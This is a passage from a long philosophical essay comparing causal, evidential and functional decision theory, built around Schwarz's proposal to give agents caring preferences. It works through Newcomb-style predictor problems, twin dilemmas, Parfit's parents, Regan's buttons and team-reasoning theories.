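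Lehtinen also accuses Binmore of breaking his own rule. Neither player in a prisoner's dilemma knows what the other has chosen, so asking what Adam would do if he knew changes the game. Lehtinen argues that if we may imagine choices the players never face, we could equally ask Adam to choose between both players playing Dove and both playing Hawk, and he would pick the first. Lehtinen thinks we should ask neither question. But an EDT or FDT agent facing an exact twin thinks she does have to choose between the two outcomes in which they act alike.

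A twin who follows EDT makes a good test of Binmore's argument. If she knew what her twin had played, her own choice would give her no further evidence about it, so she would play Hawk whether her twin had played Dove or Hawk. Binmore would therefore assign her the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Yet she plays Dove when she doesn't know what her twin has played. Binmore and a CDT agent would both call this inconsistent, but that is exactly what CDT and EDT disagree about.

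Lehtinen's own argument for Hawk depends on the same point. In his example, Adam gets 3 if both play Dove, 2 if both play Hawk, 4 if he alone plays Hawk and 1 if he alone plays Dove. If p is the probability that Eve plays Dove, then

Hawk is worth 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2p + 2

Dove is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1

Hawk is better by exactly 1, whatever p is, if we use the same p for both options, as CDT does. But suppose Adam thinks that Eve will play Dove with probability p₁ if he plays Dove and p₂ if he plays Hawk. An EDT agent in his place compares 2p₁ + 1 with 2p₂ + 2, and prefers Dove if p₁ exceeds p₂ by more than one half. With an exact twin, p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, so Dove is worth 3 and Hawk is worth 2. The payoffs are the same as before and still include everything Adam cares about. The rule against changing them therefore counts against Schwarz's proposal as a solution to the original problem,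 but it doesn't determine what the solution is.

Heighn's objection depends on Lehtinen and Hausman being right to reject the revealed-preference view that choices define payoffs. If that view were correct, a Twinky who stayed silent would count as having wanted to, and no selfish agent could stay silent because she follows FDT. The original problem would then have only one possible answer.

### What Schwarz was trying to do

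Schwarz replied to Heighn that making agents care about others, or about their own integrity, does change the decision problem, and that this is "exactly the point". He thinks such agents do better for themselves than purely selfish ones in many realistic situations. So if he were building an agent to do well for itself, he would make it care about these things rather than implement FDT. He also denies that CDT failed the original problems. He withdrew the word "insane" for FDT's advice to Twinky because he finds that case tricky, but he still thinks she should confess.

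Schwarz says that Heighn gives no argument that CDT gets the original cases wrong. He would bet that most people share his intuitions about blackmail and about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, though he doesn't extend the bet to the twin dilemma. He thinks a counterintuitive view needs better arguments than an intuitive one. But Heighn does have an argument, which is that Twinky and her clone serve one year each if they follow FDT and five if they follow CDT.

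### The argument from success

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case for FDT on comparisons like this one. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, they say that defenders of all three theories can agree that it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want out of life. It would be odd, they think, if parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children in case the children adopted the "correct" theory and did worse. The argument seems to run as follows:

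1. Among agents with the same wants, those who follow FDT get more utility than those who follow CDT or EDT.
2. If the people who follow a theory get the most utility, that theory is the right account of rational choice.
3. Therefore FDT is the right account of rational choice.

An engineer might be more interested in a practical version of the argument. It keeps the claim that FDT agents get more utility, but adds that nobody can get the same results by building any other kind of agent. The conclusion is that engineers should build FDT agents.

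Schwarz's proposal undermines the practical version of the argument for FDT. If a CDT agent who keeps her promises loses no more money in the desert than an FDT agent, an engineer doesn't need FDT to get that result. But the proposal doesn't affect the argument for FDT as a theory of rational choice. His caring agents want different things, so they aren't a counterexample to a claim about agents who want the same things. They also give us no evidence about whether success is a sign of rationality.

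Schwarz has a different reason for rejecting the step from success to rationality. He thinks that how someone got into a situation usually doesn't affect what she should choose once she is there. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, he says the standard response from people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that one-boxers tend to end up richer because the predictor has given them a better pair of boxes to choose from, not because they choose better.

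Heighn defends the step by arguing that asking what to do is the same as asking what kind of agent to be, because the only way to do something is to have a decision procedure that does it. Anyone who refuses a blackmailer is a refuser at that moment, but the blackmailer responded to what her victim was like before she wrote to him. An agent can have good reason to want to have been a refuser and still have good reason to pay once the letter arrives. Heighn would have to show that the reason to pay is a bad one, and the equivalence of the two questions doesn't show that.

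MacAskill proposes a version of CDT that answers both questions. His "global" theory evaluates acts, characters and anything else by their expected utility. On this theory, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates, if other people can tell what she is like or will deal with her again. What Schwarz's engineer does is consistent with this theory, because she gives her agent a character with higher expected utility, even if the original selfish agent ought to have defected.

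### Comparing agents with the same wants

Defenders of FDT can answer that Schwarz has compared the wrong agents. To find out which theory is better, we should compare agents who follow different theories but want the same things.

The table gives material losses, using the figures from the earlier cases. Comparing two theories means reading along a row.

| Agents | Following CDT | Following FDT |
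|---|---|---|
| Selfish twins | 5 years each | 1 year each |
| Twins with equal concern | 1 year each | 1 year each |
| Hitchhiker who doesn't mind breaking her word | $990,000 on average | $10,990 on average |
| Hitchhiker who strongly dislikes breaking her word | $10,990 on average | $10,990 on average |

(The CDT twins with equal concern stay silent unless each is certain that the other will confess.) By this measure, FDT does better than CDT with selfish agents and equally well with the others. Schwarz can remove FDT's advantage by choosing agents who aren't selfish, but he can't make CDT do better than FDT in these cases.

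The table also raises a problem for the argument from success. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that anyone can invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", on which people should choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It does very well if a predictor pays only the people who follow it. They argue that Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor responds to what people decide, however they reach the decision, and they call problems of this kind fair. But in a fair problem, two agents who would decide alike do equally well, whatever theories they follow. If a driver rescues everyone who will pay, she rescues both the FDT agent and the promise-keeper. Success in fair problems can therefore show that it is good to be someone who pays, but it can't by itself show that FDT gives the right reason for paying. This is why the FDT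 side has to insist on agents with the same wants.

### Whether success has a neutral measure

Even for agents with the same wants, it isn't clear what else should stay the same. In Schwarz's Procreation example, a woman is deciding whether to have a child. She knows that having one would make her miserable, though she would rather be miserable than not exist. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, she would probably never have been born, so FDT tells her to have the child. A woman who follows CDT and has the same father stays childless and has a much better life.

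Heighn calls this unfair, because it punishes the woman for following FDT and not for anything she decides. In the reply to Schwarz, Heighn considers women whose fathers followed CDT instead. Heighn argues that an FDT daughter would then stay childless and happy, while a CDT daughter wouldn't exist, because her father would have chosen not to have her. But a CDT father would have made the same choice whatever theory his daughter was going to follow, so the FDT daughter wouldn't exist either. FDT comes out ahead only if each woman's father follows the same theory she does. Heighn revises the case to make this so, despite objecting when Schwarz changes what the agents want.

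Schwarz finds the same difficulty in Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem. They count a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in it. Schwarz argues that if the dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. Defenders of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is not fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control. He sees a reading on which FDT agents do get more utility over the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

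Caspar Oesterheld makes the point more generally in *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* He argues that there is no agreed way to tell, even for a single problem, which theory does better. He thinks choosing a measure is probably as hard as choosing a theory, because each plausible theory has a measure that suits it. When a commenter raised this argument, Heighn answered that the utilities in the twin dilemma provide a clear measure. Heighn also suggested an experiment to show that EDT is wrong, in which a thousand people, half of them with termites, face a problem called XOR Blackmail.

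In XOR Blackmail, termites would cost a homeowner $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who knows whether she has them sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either she has termites or she will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Paying has no effect on whether she has termites. An EDT agent pays, because paying is evidence that she has none, while CDT and FDT agents refuse.

| What we count | People who would pay | People who would refuse |
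|---|---|---|
| Average loss of everyone in the experiment | $500,500 | $500,000 |
| Average loss of those who receive a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Refusers do better in the experiment if we count everybody. If we count only people who receive a letter, payers do much better, because the predictor writes to payers only when they don't have termites and to refusers only when they do. Both comparisons measure utility and hold everyone's wants fixed. An EDT agent with a letter in her hand will say that the comparison among letter recipients is about people in her position, and her opponents will answer that paying did not save anyone from termites. The experiment can't settle which of them is right.

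Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, defends updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. He would judge a policy by its expected utility before the agent learns which situation she is in. He argues that anyone who states a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, so that we can judge them by how they do over the whole process. This approach selects the first row, and in the blackmail case it favours refusing a sufficiently accurate blackmailer.

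MacAskill objects that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that she prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that his measure also favors hummus, because the best policy in advance is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like, which allows for learning. This answers the sandwich case. But his measure suits people who already think that a victim who has received a blackmail letter should follow the policy that looked best before it came, and a defender of CDT can still ask why she should.

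A designer can choose her own measure, so Schwarz's practical proposal doesn't need a neutral one. If she wants her agents to have as much money as possible over their lifetimes, she can count money and ignore how they reason. Her choice won't persuade anyone who disagrees with her about what the original Twinky should do. It also gives CDT no more support than FDT, since she would be just as satisfied with a selfish agent who followed FDT and earned the same amount.

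## How the disagreement returns for agents who already care

Schwarz's designer starts with selfish agents and gives them better desires. The agents will then face new problems in which the stakes are whatever they now value. If CDT, EDT and FDT still recommend different choices there, changing the agents' desires has only moved the dispute to the new problems.

### Newcomb's problem in lives

Suppose a doctor wants only to save as many patients as possible. She faces a transparent box, which holds one dose of a life-saving drug, and an opaque box, which holds either 1,000 doses or none. Each dose saves one life, and any dose she leaves behind will spoil. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the 1,000 doses in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the doctor would take only that box.

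If the doctor follows EDT, she takes only the opaque box, because she expects to save 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 lives that way and 0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1 = 11 by taking both. An FDT agent does the same if the predictor works by modelling her reasoning. If the doctor follows CDT, she takes both boxes, which saves one more patient whatever the opaque box holds. She takes the extra dose because she cares about that patient, who would die without it.

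The same disagreement arises for any prize. Let r be the predictor's accuracy, M the value of the large prize and k the value of the small one. Taking one box is worth rM to an EDT agent and taking both is worth (1 − r)M + k, so EDT recommends one box when

(2r − 1)M > k

CDT recommends both boxes whenever k is above zero. How much the doctor cares about her patients makes no difference, as long as she cares at all. If she counted a patient's life at a tenth of her own, M and k would both be a tenth as large, and neither theory's recommendation would change. EDT recommends one box when the accuracy is above 50.05% with a thousand doses against one, or above 55% with ten against one.

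If both boxes are transparent and the doctor can see 1,001 doses, only FDT tells her to leave one behind, which would mean letting a patient die with the drug within reach. That is harder to accept than leaving $1,000 on a table, although the reasoning is the same.

As Schwarz concedes, the agent he would build takes both boxes in either version. The dispute also returns in cases without a predictor.

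### Parents who care about their own children

People usually care much more about some people than about others. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes two parents, here called Anna and Ben, who cannot communicate. Each can save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. Parfit gives no figures, so let the lesser harm be 4 and the greater 5. The table lists the harm to Anna's child first, then the harm to Ben's.

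| | Ben protects his own child | Ben protects Anna's child |
|---|---|---|
| Anna protects her own child | 5, 5 | 0, 9 |
| Anna protects Ben's child | 9, 0 | 4, 4 |

Whatever Ben does, Anna's child suffers 4 less if she protects it, and the same is true for Ben's child if he protects it. So if each parent cares only about their own child, both should protect their own under CDT. Each child then suffers 5, when it would have suffered 4 if each parent had protected the other's child. If Anna and Ben reason exactly alike, they face a twin prisoner's dilemma, even though each might die for their own child. Under EDT and FDT, each should protect the other's child.

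The condition for Newcomb's problem applies here too, with the other parent's protection as the large prize. If r is the chance that the parents choose alike, an EDT parent protects the other's child only if (2r − 1) × 5 exceeds 4, which requires r to be above 90%. For CDT parents to make the same choice, a designer would have to make each one count harm to the other's child as more than four fifths as bad as harm to their own.

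Parfit traces such dilemmas to cases where a theory gives different people different aims, how well each achieves them depends partly on what others do, and nobody's choice affects anybody else's. He thinks cases with only two parents are unlikely but cases with many people are common. Fishermen on an overfished lake can each feed their own children slightly better by catching more, but if they all do so, all the children go hungry. Two lawyers who each put their own client first can leave both clients worse off, and governments that put their own citizens first can do the same to their citizens. He concludes that the dilemmas come from giving priority to anyone, whether oneself or somebody else. A designer who builds each of her agents to be devoted to a different person therefore has not removed the prisoner's dilemma.

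Parfit would revise the morality that produces these results. When everyone successfully pursues their own moral aims and everyone's aims are achieved less well as a result, he proposes that we should all ideally do what would better achieve each person's aims. Anna and Ben would then protect each other's children. Since some people will not comply, he adds that a fisherman should limit his catch if enough others limit theirs.

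### Two agents with one goal

According to Parfit, a theory that gives everyone the same aims cannot produce dilemmas of this kind. A designer might therefore give all her agents the same goal, so that none of them favors anyone. An example from the philosopher Donald Regan shows why she may still have a problem.

Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. If both push, the world is worth 10. If neither does, it is worth 6, and if only one does, it is worth 0. Both already want the world to be as good as possible, so more concern for each other would not help them. Adding α times the other's payoff to each agent's own would only multiply every payoff by 1 + α.

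If Whiff follows CDT and thinks that Poof will push with probability p, pushing is worth 10p to her and not pushing is worth 6(1 − p), so she pushes only if p is above 0.375. If two CDT agents each think the other is less likely than that to push, neither will push, and each will be right that pushing alone would have made things worse. If Whiff and Poof are twins, EDT and FDT recommend pushing whatever the twins expected at the start, because it is worth 10 if both push and 6 if neither does. Schwarz's prisoners faced a similar choice, a stag hunt, when they cared about each other moderately, but they could escape it by caring more.

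Regan objects that act utilitarianism doesn't guarantee the seemingly obvious answer, that both should push. If neither pushes, each is still doing the best she can given what the other does. Having each agent treat the other's two choices as equally likely doesn't solve the problem in general. It works in the original example, where pushing then has an expected value of 5 and not pushing has 3. But suppose the world is worth 5 when Whiff alone pushes and everything else stays the same. Whiff still pushes, since her expected values are 7.5 for pushing and 3 for not pushing, but Poof doesn't, since his are 5 and 5.5. They end up with 5, less than if neither had pushed.

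An agreement to push helps CDT agents only if it makes each more confident that the other will push, because someone who expects the other to break the agreement should break it too. In ordinary life, people who can talk to each other will usually get well past 37.5% confidence. This disagreement is thus milder than the one over the prisoner's dilemma, since CDT permits both agents to push and merely fails to require it. The philosopher Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, objects to act utilitarianism on related grounds. An agent's options often depend on what other moral agents will do, which depends partly on what they think they ought to do. Hayward concludes that moral guidance cannot simply be a matter of reacting to the world as one finds it. (Some theorists respond by having agents ask what they should do as a team.)

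### How care raises the stakes

Caring about others can even make it matter more which theory is right. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues imagine an altruist who is unsure whether to follow CDT or EDT. She faces a smaller version of the doctor's problem, with one dose in the first box and either ten doses or none in the second. Under EDT, taking only the second box saves an expected 9.9 lives, 8.8 more than the 1.1 saved by taking both. Under CDT, taking both saves one more life than taking only the second.

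MacAskill and colleagues argue that she should hedge, as someone might when unsure which of two moral views is right. A simple way to hedge is to multiply each difference by her confidence in the theory that produces it. She then takes one box if she gives EDT a probability above about 10%, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right.

They add that she probably isn't alone. If humanity has a long future, or if the universe is very large, many other agents will face similar problems and reason much as she does. Her taking one box is evidence that they will too, and that their patients will get ten doses each. An EDT altruist counts those patients, while a CDT altruist cares about them just as much but leaves them out because she can't affect what happens to them. Correlated agents therefore raise the stakes according to EDT but not according to CDT.

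| Other agents certain to choose as she does | Confidence in EDT at which she switches to one box |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% |
| 10 | 1.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.011% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000011% |

The other agents need not be exact copies. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that for an altruist who is 99% confident in CDT, 1,025 others are enough even if her taking one box makes each of them only 1% more likely to do the same.

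None of this would move a selfish agent, who doesn't mind what distant strangers receive. In the usual dollar version of Newcomb's problem, EDT favours one box by $979,000 and CDT favours both by $1,000. If the agent has n exact copies elsewhere and gives each a care weight of α, the first figure becomes

$979,000 × (1 + αn)

and the second stays at $1,000. With α at 0, the copies add nothing. With α at only 0.01, a thousand copies make the stakes eleven times as high for EDT. A designer who makes her agent care about others, hoping to avoid the dispute between the theories, thereby gives the agent more reason to worry about it.

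MacAskill and colleagues discuss several weak points in the Wager. The altruist needs a rule for hedging between theories, but she may be unsure which rule is right, and then unsure how to choose between rules. They call this regress a major challenge and assume that it can be solved. Their best argument for hedging is an example in which the altruist, before choosing, can pay $5 to read a book from the future that proves which decision theory is correct. If she ought simply to follow the correct theory, whether or not she knows which one it is, she should not pay, because both theories rank paying $5 and then acting correctly below acting correctly without paying. But refusing to pay seems reckless when lives are at stake.

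The argument also requires that more agents choose as she does than choose the opposite, and that those who choose alike want compatible things. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of an evil twin who always makes the same choice as she does and gives his winnings to an organisation that undoes the good she does. If his prizes are half the size of hers, he halves the stakes for EDT. In an infinite universe, she also needs a way to compare worlds that each contain infinitely many saved lives, and every proposal for doing so has serious problems.

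Even if these problems can be fixed, the Wager is only a guide to how an altruist should act while she is unsure which decision theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues think it supports both EDT and FDT over CDT, because FDT, like EDT, takes account of agents who choose alike without affecting each other. But the Wager isn't evidence that EDT or FDT is true, and someone certain of CDT has no reason to hedge.

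### Whether anyone could face Newcomb's problem

The cases of the doctor, the altruist and her distant counterparts all need a predictor, so Schwarz can reply, as he does for his own agent, that Newcomb's problem practically never arises in worlds like ours. Other philosophers have gone further. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) quotes Arif Ahmed, who calls the problem a "science-fictional situation" that no real person has faced or ever will. José Luis Bermúdez examined the proposed real-life cases and argued that none was a genuine Newcomb problem. As Neal reports, Bermúdez challenged his opponents to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it requires.

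Neal responds to the challenge by noting that EDT and CDT conflict whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, so she doesn't have to be nearly perfect. She only has to sort people into groups that tend to choose differently from one another. For example, she could sort participants into sixteen groups by whether they were born in North America, whether they have taken a philosophy course, whether they are under 180 cm tall and whether their brain is larger than 1,300 cm³.

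In one of his examples, four fifths of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor always guesses the majority choice of a person's group, she correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. The standard problem requires equal accuracy for both. She can achieve this by predicting one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. She then correctly predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

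She also needs to know how often each group takes one box, and she can't rely on what people say they would do. Neal suggests that she first run fake trials, with false evidence of her accuracy, and record what people choose. If the records don't support the accuracy she claimed, she runs more trials and claims a lower accuracy, until her claim matches the records. The scheme requires a lot of money and what Neal calls "flexible ethical principles", but no new technology.

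The hardest requirement is that participants must not know both their own category and what the predictor does with people in it. If a participant knows both, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, and EDT will also recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds this flaw in a published story about a game show, in which the predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. The student knows that nearly all her classmates take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides.

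A 1992 experiment gives some reason to think such a predictor could work. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% of them took one box. The program didn't exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to those answers would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly. That figure is probably too high, as Neal notes, because they chose the rule by looking at the same 40 people. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

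Neal has therefore shown that Newcomb's problem is possible, though not that it is common. Its possibility is enough to answer Ahmed and Bermúdez, but Neal acknowledges that practical, ethical and financial obstacles will probably keep anyone from setting up his scenarios.

Neal also believes that once people see how the predictor works, they will agree that taking both boxes is right. His account shows clearly that a participant's choice cannot change her group or what is already in the box, but defenders of EDT never denied that. An EDT doctor can accept everything he says about the mechanism and still expect, at 77% accuracy, to save 770 lives by taking one box and 231 by taking both.

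### What participants have to want

Neal lists the assumptions that turn his scenario into a Newcomb problem, and two of them concern what a participant wants. First, she must care only about how much money she gets and value each dollar equally. Second, she must care only about the money from this one occasion, with no wish to influence later predictions, affect what other participants receive, or save the predictor money.

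Schwarz's caring agent breaks these rules, but they are easy to rewrite for her. Neal calls the assumption that each dollar is equally valuable a convenience, because one can adjust the prizes until the differences in value have the right proportions. The doctor's problem replaces dollars with lives. The rules have to exclude any other way her choice could affect something she cares about.

Some predictors would leave such a route open. Suppose the predictor keeps updating her records, so that each doctor's choice slightly affects her predictions about later doctors of the same kind. A doctor who takes one box then makes later ones slightly more likely to find 1,000 doses. If she cares about their patients as much as her own, under CDT she should take one box if this effect is worth more than one life in total. A doctor who followed CDT but cared only about her own patients would take both.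 Concern for others therefore makes CDT and EDT agree in this case, but they disagree again if the predictor stops updating her records before the doctor arrives.

Care may also matter when the predictor is almost perfect. Neal argues that nobody could predict people that well without simulating their thoughts in detail, which is beyond present technology and may always be. If functionalism is right, and having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of, the simulated person would be conscious and couldn't tell that she was a simulation. Neal concludes that CDT then recommends taking one box, because the person deciding may be the simulation, whose choice causes the predictor to fill the box.

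This works well for the doctor. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the original. If she is the simulation, taking one box saves 1,000 people, and if she is the original, it saves one fewer person than taking both. But a participant who wants money only for herself, and who regards her original as someone else, has no reason to fill the box if she is the simulation, because she will never receive any of the money. To take one box, she has to care about the original. A care weight just above 0.001 is enough, because a 50% chance of giving the original $1,000,000 then outweighs a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Two CDT twins cooperated at the same care weight when the stakes were $1,000 and $1,000,000. So Schwarz's agent may agree with EDT about the most fantastic version of Newcomb's problem and still disagree about the feasible one.

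### Rarity and the choice of theory

A designer has good reason to consider how often a problem comes up, but she also has to consider the stakes. Suppose that one in a million of her agent's decisions is the doctor's problem. Taking one box saves 979 more lives on average than taking both, so an agent that takes both loses about one life per thousand decisions, which would be a serious defect. If the problem came up once in a trillion decisions, the loss would be about one life per billion decisions, and almost any practical advantage of CDT would outweigh it.

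A caring agent has a stake in every problem in which the prizes go to strangers, while a selfish agent can ignore them all. The more she cares about, the more cases involving a twin or a predictor can matter to her. She therefore can't dismiss the dispute just because predictors rarely offer people money.

Parfit's fishermen case needs no predictor. Suppose there are a thousand fishermen, and by holding back, each gives up one unit of food for his own children and adds a hundredth of a unit to every other family's supply. A father who follows CDT and cares only about his own children keeps fishing. If he follows EDT instead, he holds back when doing so is evidence that each of the others is at least about ten percentage points more likely to hold back too. Whether real fishermen are that much alike is an open question, particularly once a man has taken account of everything else he knows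 about his neighbours. But Schwarz says that situations like the twin dilemma, which has the same structure, arguably come up a lot, and this is why he wants his agents to care about others.

He could answer that the fishermen should care about each other's children too. If they care enough, CDT recommends holding back, and the theories agree. The claim that the remaining disagreements are rare is therefore more believable for impartial agents than for loving parents. But even impartial agents can end up like Whiff and Poof, and an engineer who builds many similar agents should expect them to face such problems more often than people do. Neal thinks that, under the usual assumptions, CDT is right to recommend defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and staying at home instead of voting in large elections. Those assumptions rule out most people's actual motives.

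Rarity matters less to which theory is correct. Each theory applies to any case that fits its definitions, including cases that nobody will ever face. If CDT gives the doctor bad advice, it is wrong about her problem, however unlikely that problem is. If it gives her good advice, the predictor is responsible for the lives lost by doctors who follow it. Someone who thinks the case is far-fetched can still take a side. Ahmed, for example, denies that anyone will ever face it, but he and Huw Price have argued that taking one box brings a better average return.

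Unusual cases can still be poor evidence, because people's intuitions about them may be unreliable. Shafir and Tversky found that some people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they don't know what the other player has done, but would defect if they knew, whether the other player had cooperated or defected. They suspected that the same confusion leads some people to take one box in Newcomb's problem. This is a reason to describe cases concretely, as Neal does, and to put less trust in quick reactions to a mysterious predictor. The same caution applies to both sides, since Schwarz's Procreation example against FDT also relies on an unusual case, a father who followed FDT.

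## Telling changed preferences from changed reasoning

Schwarz changes what agents want, while FDT changes how they reason. Other philosophers and economists have described how people with ordinary, even selfish, desires could reason their way to cooperation. But if nobody could tell from an agent's behaviour which one a designer had changed, Schwarz and the defenders of FDT might be describing the same agent in different words.

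### Theories that leave the wants alone

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does what best serves her own ends, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate, as long as this leaves her better off than if everybody defected. With everyone else, she acts like a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their characters better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

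He then asks which kind of person it pays to be. Suppose a fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers. Let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other, and q the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them into cooperating. With the usual payoffs T, R, P and S, the average results are

Constrained: P + rp(R − P) − (1 − r)q(P − S)

Straightforward: P + rq(T − P)

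If the population is evenly split, a constrained maximiser does better with Yudkowsky and Soares's figures once p is about 0.2% larger than q. With Schwarz's prison sentences, p must be more than two and a half times q.

This is close to Frank's account of the conscience, except that Frank's honest partner would feel guilty about cheating, while Gauthier's constrained maximiser may not. Gauthier assumes that people take no interest in each other's welfare because he wants to show that even such people have reason to be moral. If his argument relied on fellow feeling, it would give people without that feeling no reason to be moral.

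Critics have mostly attacked Gauthier's next step, from the claim that being a constrained maximiser is advantageous to the claim that it is rational to act like one when the time comes. He narrowed his claim in a later paper, *Assure and Threaten* (1994), arguing that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than she would have been without the plan. By this test the hitchhiker should pay, because without her plan to pay she would have died in the desert. But Donald should give in once Stormy makes her demand, because defying her would leave him worse off than if he had never planned to. Gauthier therefore agrees with FDT about paying the driver but not about defying the blackmailer.

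Schwarz has another explanation of how a rational agent might come to pay. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, he considers agents who can bind themselves in advance to a plan, which they later carry out without making any further decision. A rational agent who had bound herself to take one box would do so, but not by deciding to. He also doubts that such a disposition must be profitable. In his "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. A commenter answers that people judge each other's trustworthiness all the time, while vengeful demons are rare. That seems a fair defence of Gauthier too, though it makes his argument depend on what the world is like.

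In *How We Cooperate* (2019), the economist John Roemer changes the question each player asks. His Kantian optimiser asks which choice she would like everyone to make. If the players' situations differ, she asks whether she would like everyone to scale their actions up or down by the same proportion. In both cases she considers only her own payoff.

For each unit it produced, each of the two rival firms earned 12 minus their combined output. If both produce x, each earns x(12 − 2x), which is highest when x is 3. Two selfish managers who reason in Roemer's way therefore produce 3 each and earn 18, whereas ordinary selfish managers produced 4 and earned 16. To get the same outputs by changing what ordinary managers want, the owners would have to give both a care weight of 1. A selfish manager who knew her rival was producing 3 could earn 20.25 by producing 4.5, but a Kantian optimiser doesn't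 ask what she could gain by changing alone.

Roemer contrasts his approach with behavioural economics, which typically adds altruism or a taste for fairness to people's preferences and then has them optimise in the usual way. He thinks people can act in solidarity because they are in the same position, without affection for one another. But they need to trust that enough others will reason as they do.

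The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed theories of team reasoning. Bacharach's main account is *Beyond Individual Choice*, published posthumously in 2006. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", works out which combination of acts would be best for the group, and then does her part. Both writers use the game Hi-Lo to show why adding concern for others isn't enough. Two people each choose High or Low. Both get 10 if they both choose High, both get 1 if they both choose Low, and otherwise they get nothing. It seems obvious that they should choose High, but an individual who expects the other to choose Low does better to choose Low. As in Regan's case of the two buttons, caring about each other only multiplies their payoffs, so Low is still the best reply to Low.

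Colman, Körner and colleagues (2011), in *Mutual support in games*, study a much more extreme change in preferences, in which each player tries only to maximise the other's payoff. Such players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium in Sen's assurance game, because a player who switches to cooperation alone makes the other worse off. Colman and colleagues argue that wanting the highest combined payoff fully solves these problems only when players also reason as a team.

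Team reasoning can also lead people to cooperate less than care does. In Dubey and Tauman's dilemma, two cooperators lose $6 between them, two defectors lose $10, and a cooperator and a defector lose $13. Suppose each player has an even chance of being a team reasoner and otherwise defects. If the team reasoners plan to cooperate, the pair loses $10.50 on average, so they should plan to defect, which limits the loss to $10. They should plan to cooperate only if each player is more than 60% likely to be a team reasoner. But a CDT agent who cares equally about both players, and thinks her partner has an even chance of cooperating, will cooperate because this lowers the pair's expected loss. Both kinds of agent want the smallest combined loss, but the CDT agent takes her partner's behaviour as given, while the team reasoner chooses a plan for everyone who reasons as she does.

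That calculation follows Bacharach, whose team reasoner allows for people who don't join in. Sugden's team reasoner does her part only if she has reason to think that the others will do theirs. Bacharach also accepts that someone who identifies with a group comes to want what is good for the group. So in his theory, identifying with the group in a prisoner's dilemma changes both what she wants and how she reasons.

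### Whether the difference is only verbal

A sceptic could redescribe Gauthier's constrained maximiser as a CDT agent who dislikes defecting on people who cooperate with her. Likewise, the hitchhiker who pays is choosing the outcome she prefers if outcomes include whether she broke a promise.

LessWrong users argued about this eight years before Schwarz's post. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (2010) considers a hitchhiker who will be rescued only if Omega, a perfect predictor, foresees that she will later pay it one cent. She might pay because she values Omega's having the cent, or because she values only her own benefit but reasons in a way that can survive such situations. The post claims that these explanations are observationally equivalent, and favors the second because it doesn't require assuming that she cares about Omega. It applies the same argument to prisoners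 who stay silent, and even to parents who look after their children. In the parents' case, natural selection would play the part of Omega, since only people whose ancestors looked after children are here to make decisions.

The commenter Perplexed replied that natural selection probably gave people an ordinary decision theory and adjusted their utility functions. In this account, the driver reads the hitchhiker's body language, and the hitchhiker pays because she would mind breaking her promise more than losing the money. Parents "clearly include their children's welfare in their own utility functions". Perplexed accepted that AI systems might need a new decision theory, but thought that human morality did not. Schwarz later proposed very nearly the same view.

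The post's two explanations are equivalent only if we consider the rescue alone. A hitchhiker who wants Omega to have her cent would also hand it over if Omega had never rescued her, but a selfish one would not. Perplexed's explanation, a dislike of breaking promises, would give her no reason to pay, because the post stipulates that she and Omega do not communicate. Adoptive parents are hard to explain if parents are selfish but reason in a way that helped their ancestors survive, since nobody owes her existence to her own willingness to adopt. One possible reply is that genes store the reasoning only roughly.

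So ordinary wants can sometimes be distinguished from a different way of reasoning. The sceptic then has to make the wants more specific, and can always do so. For example, if wanting Omega to have the cent wrongly implies that the hitchhiker would pay without being rescued, the sceptic can say that she wants Omega to have it only when Omega has rescued her because it foresaw that she would pay.

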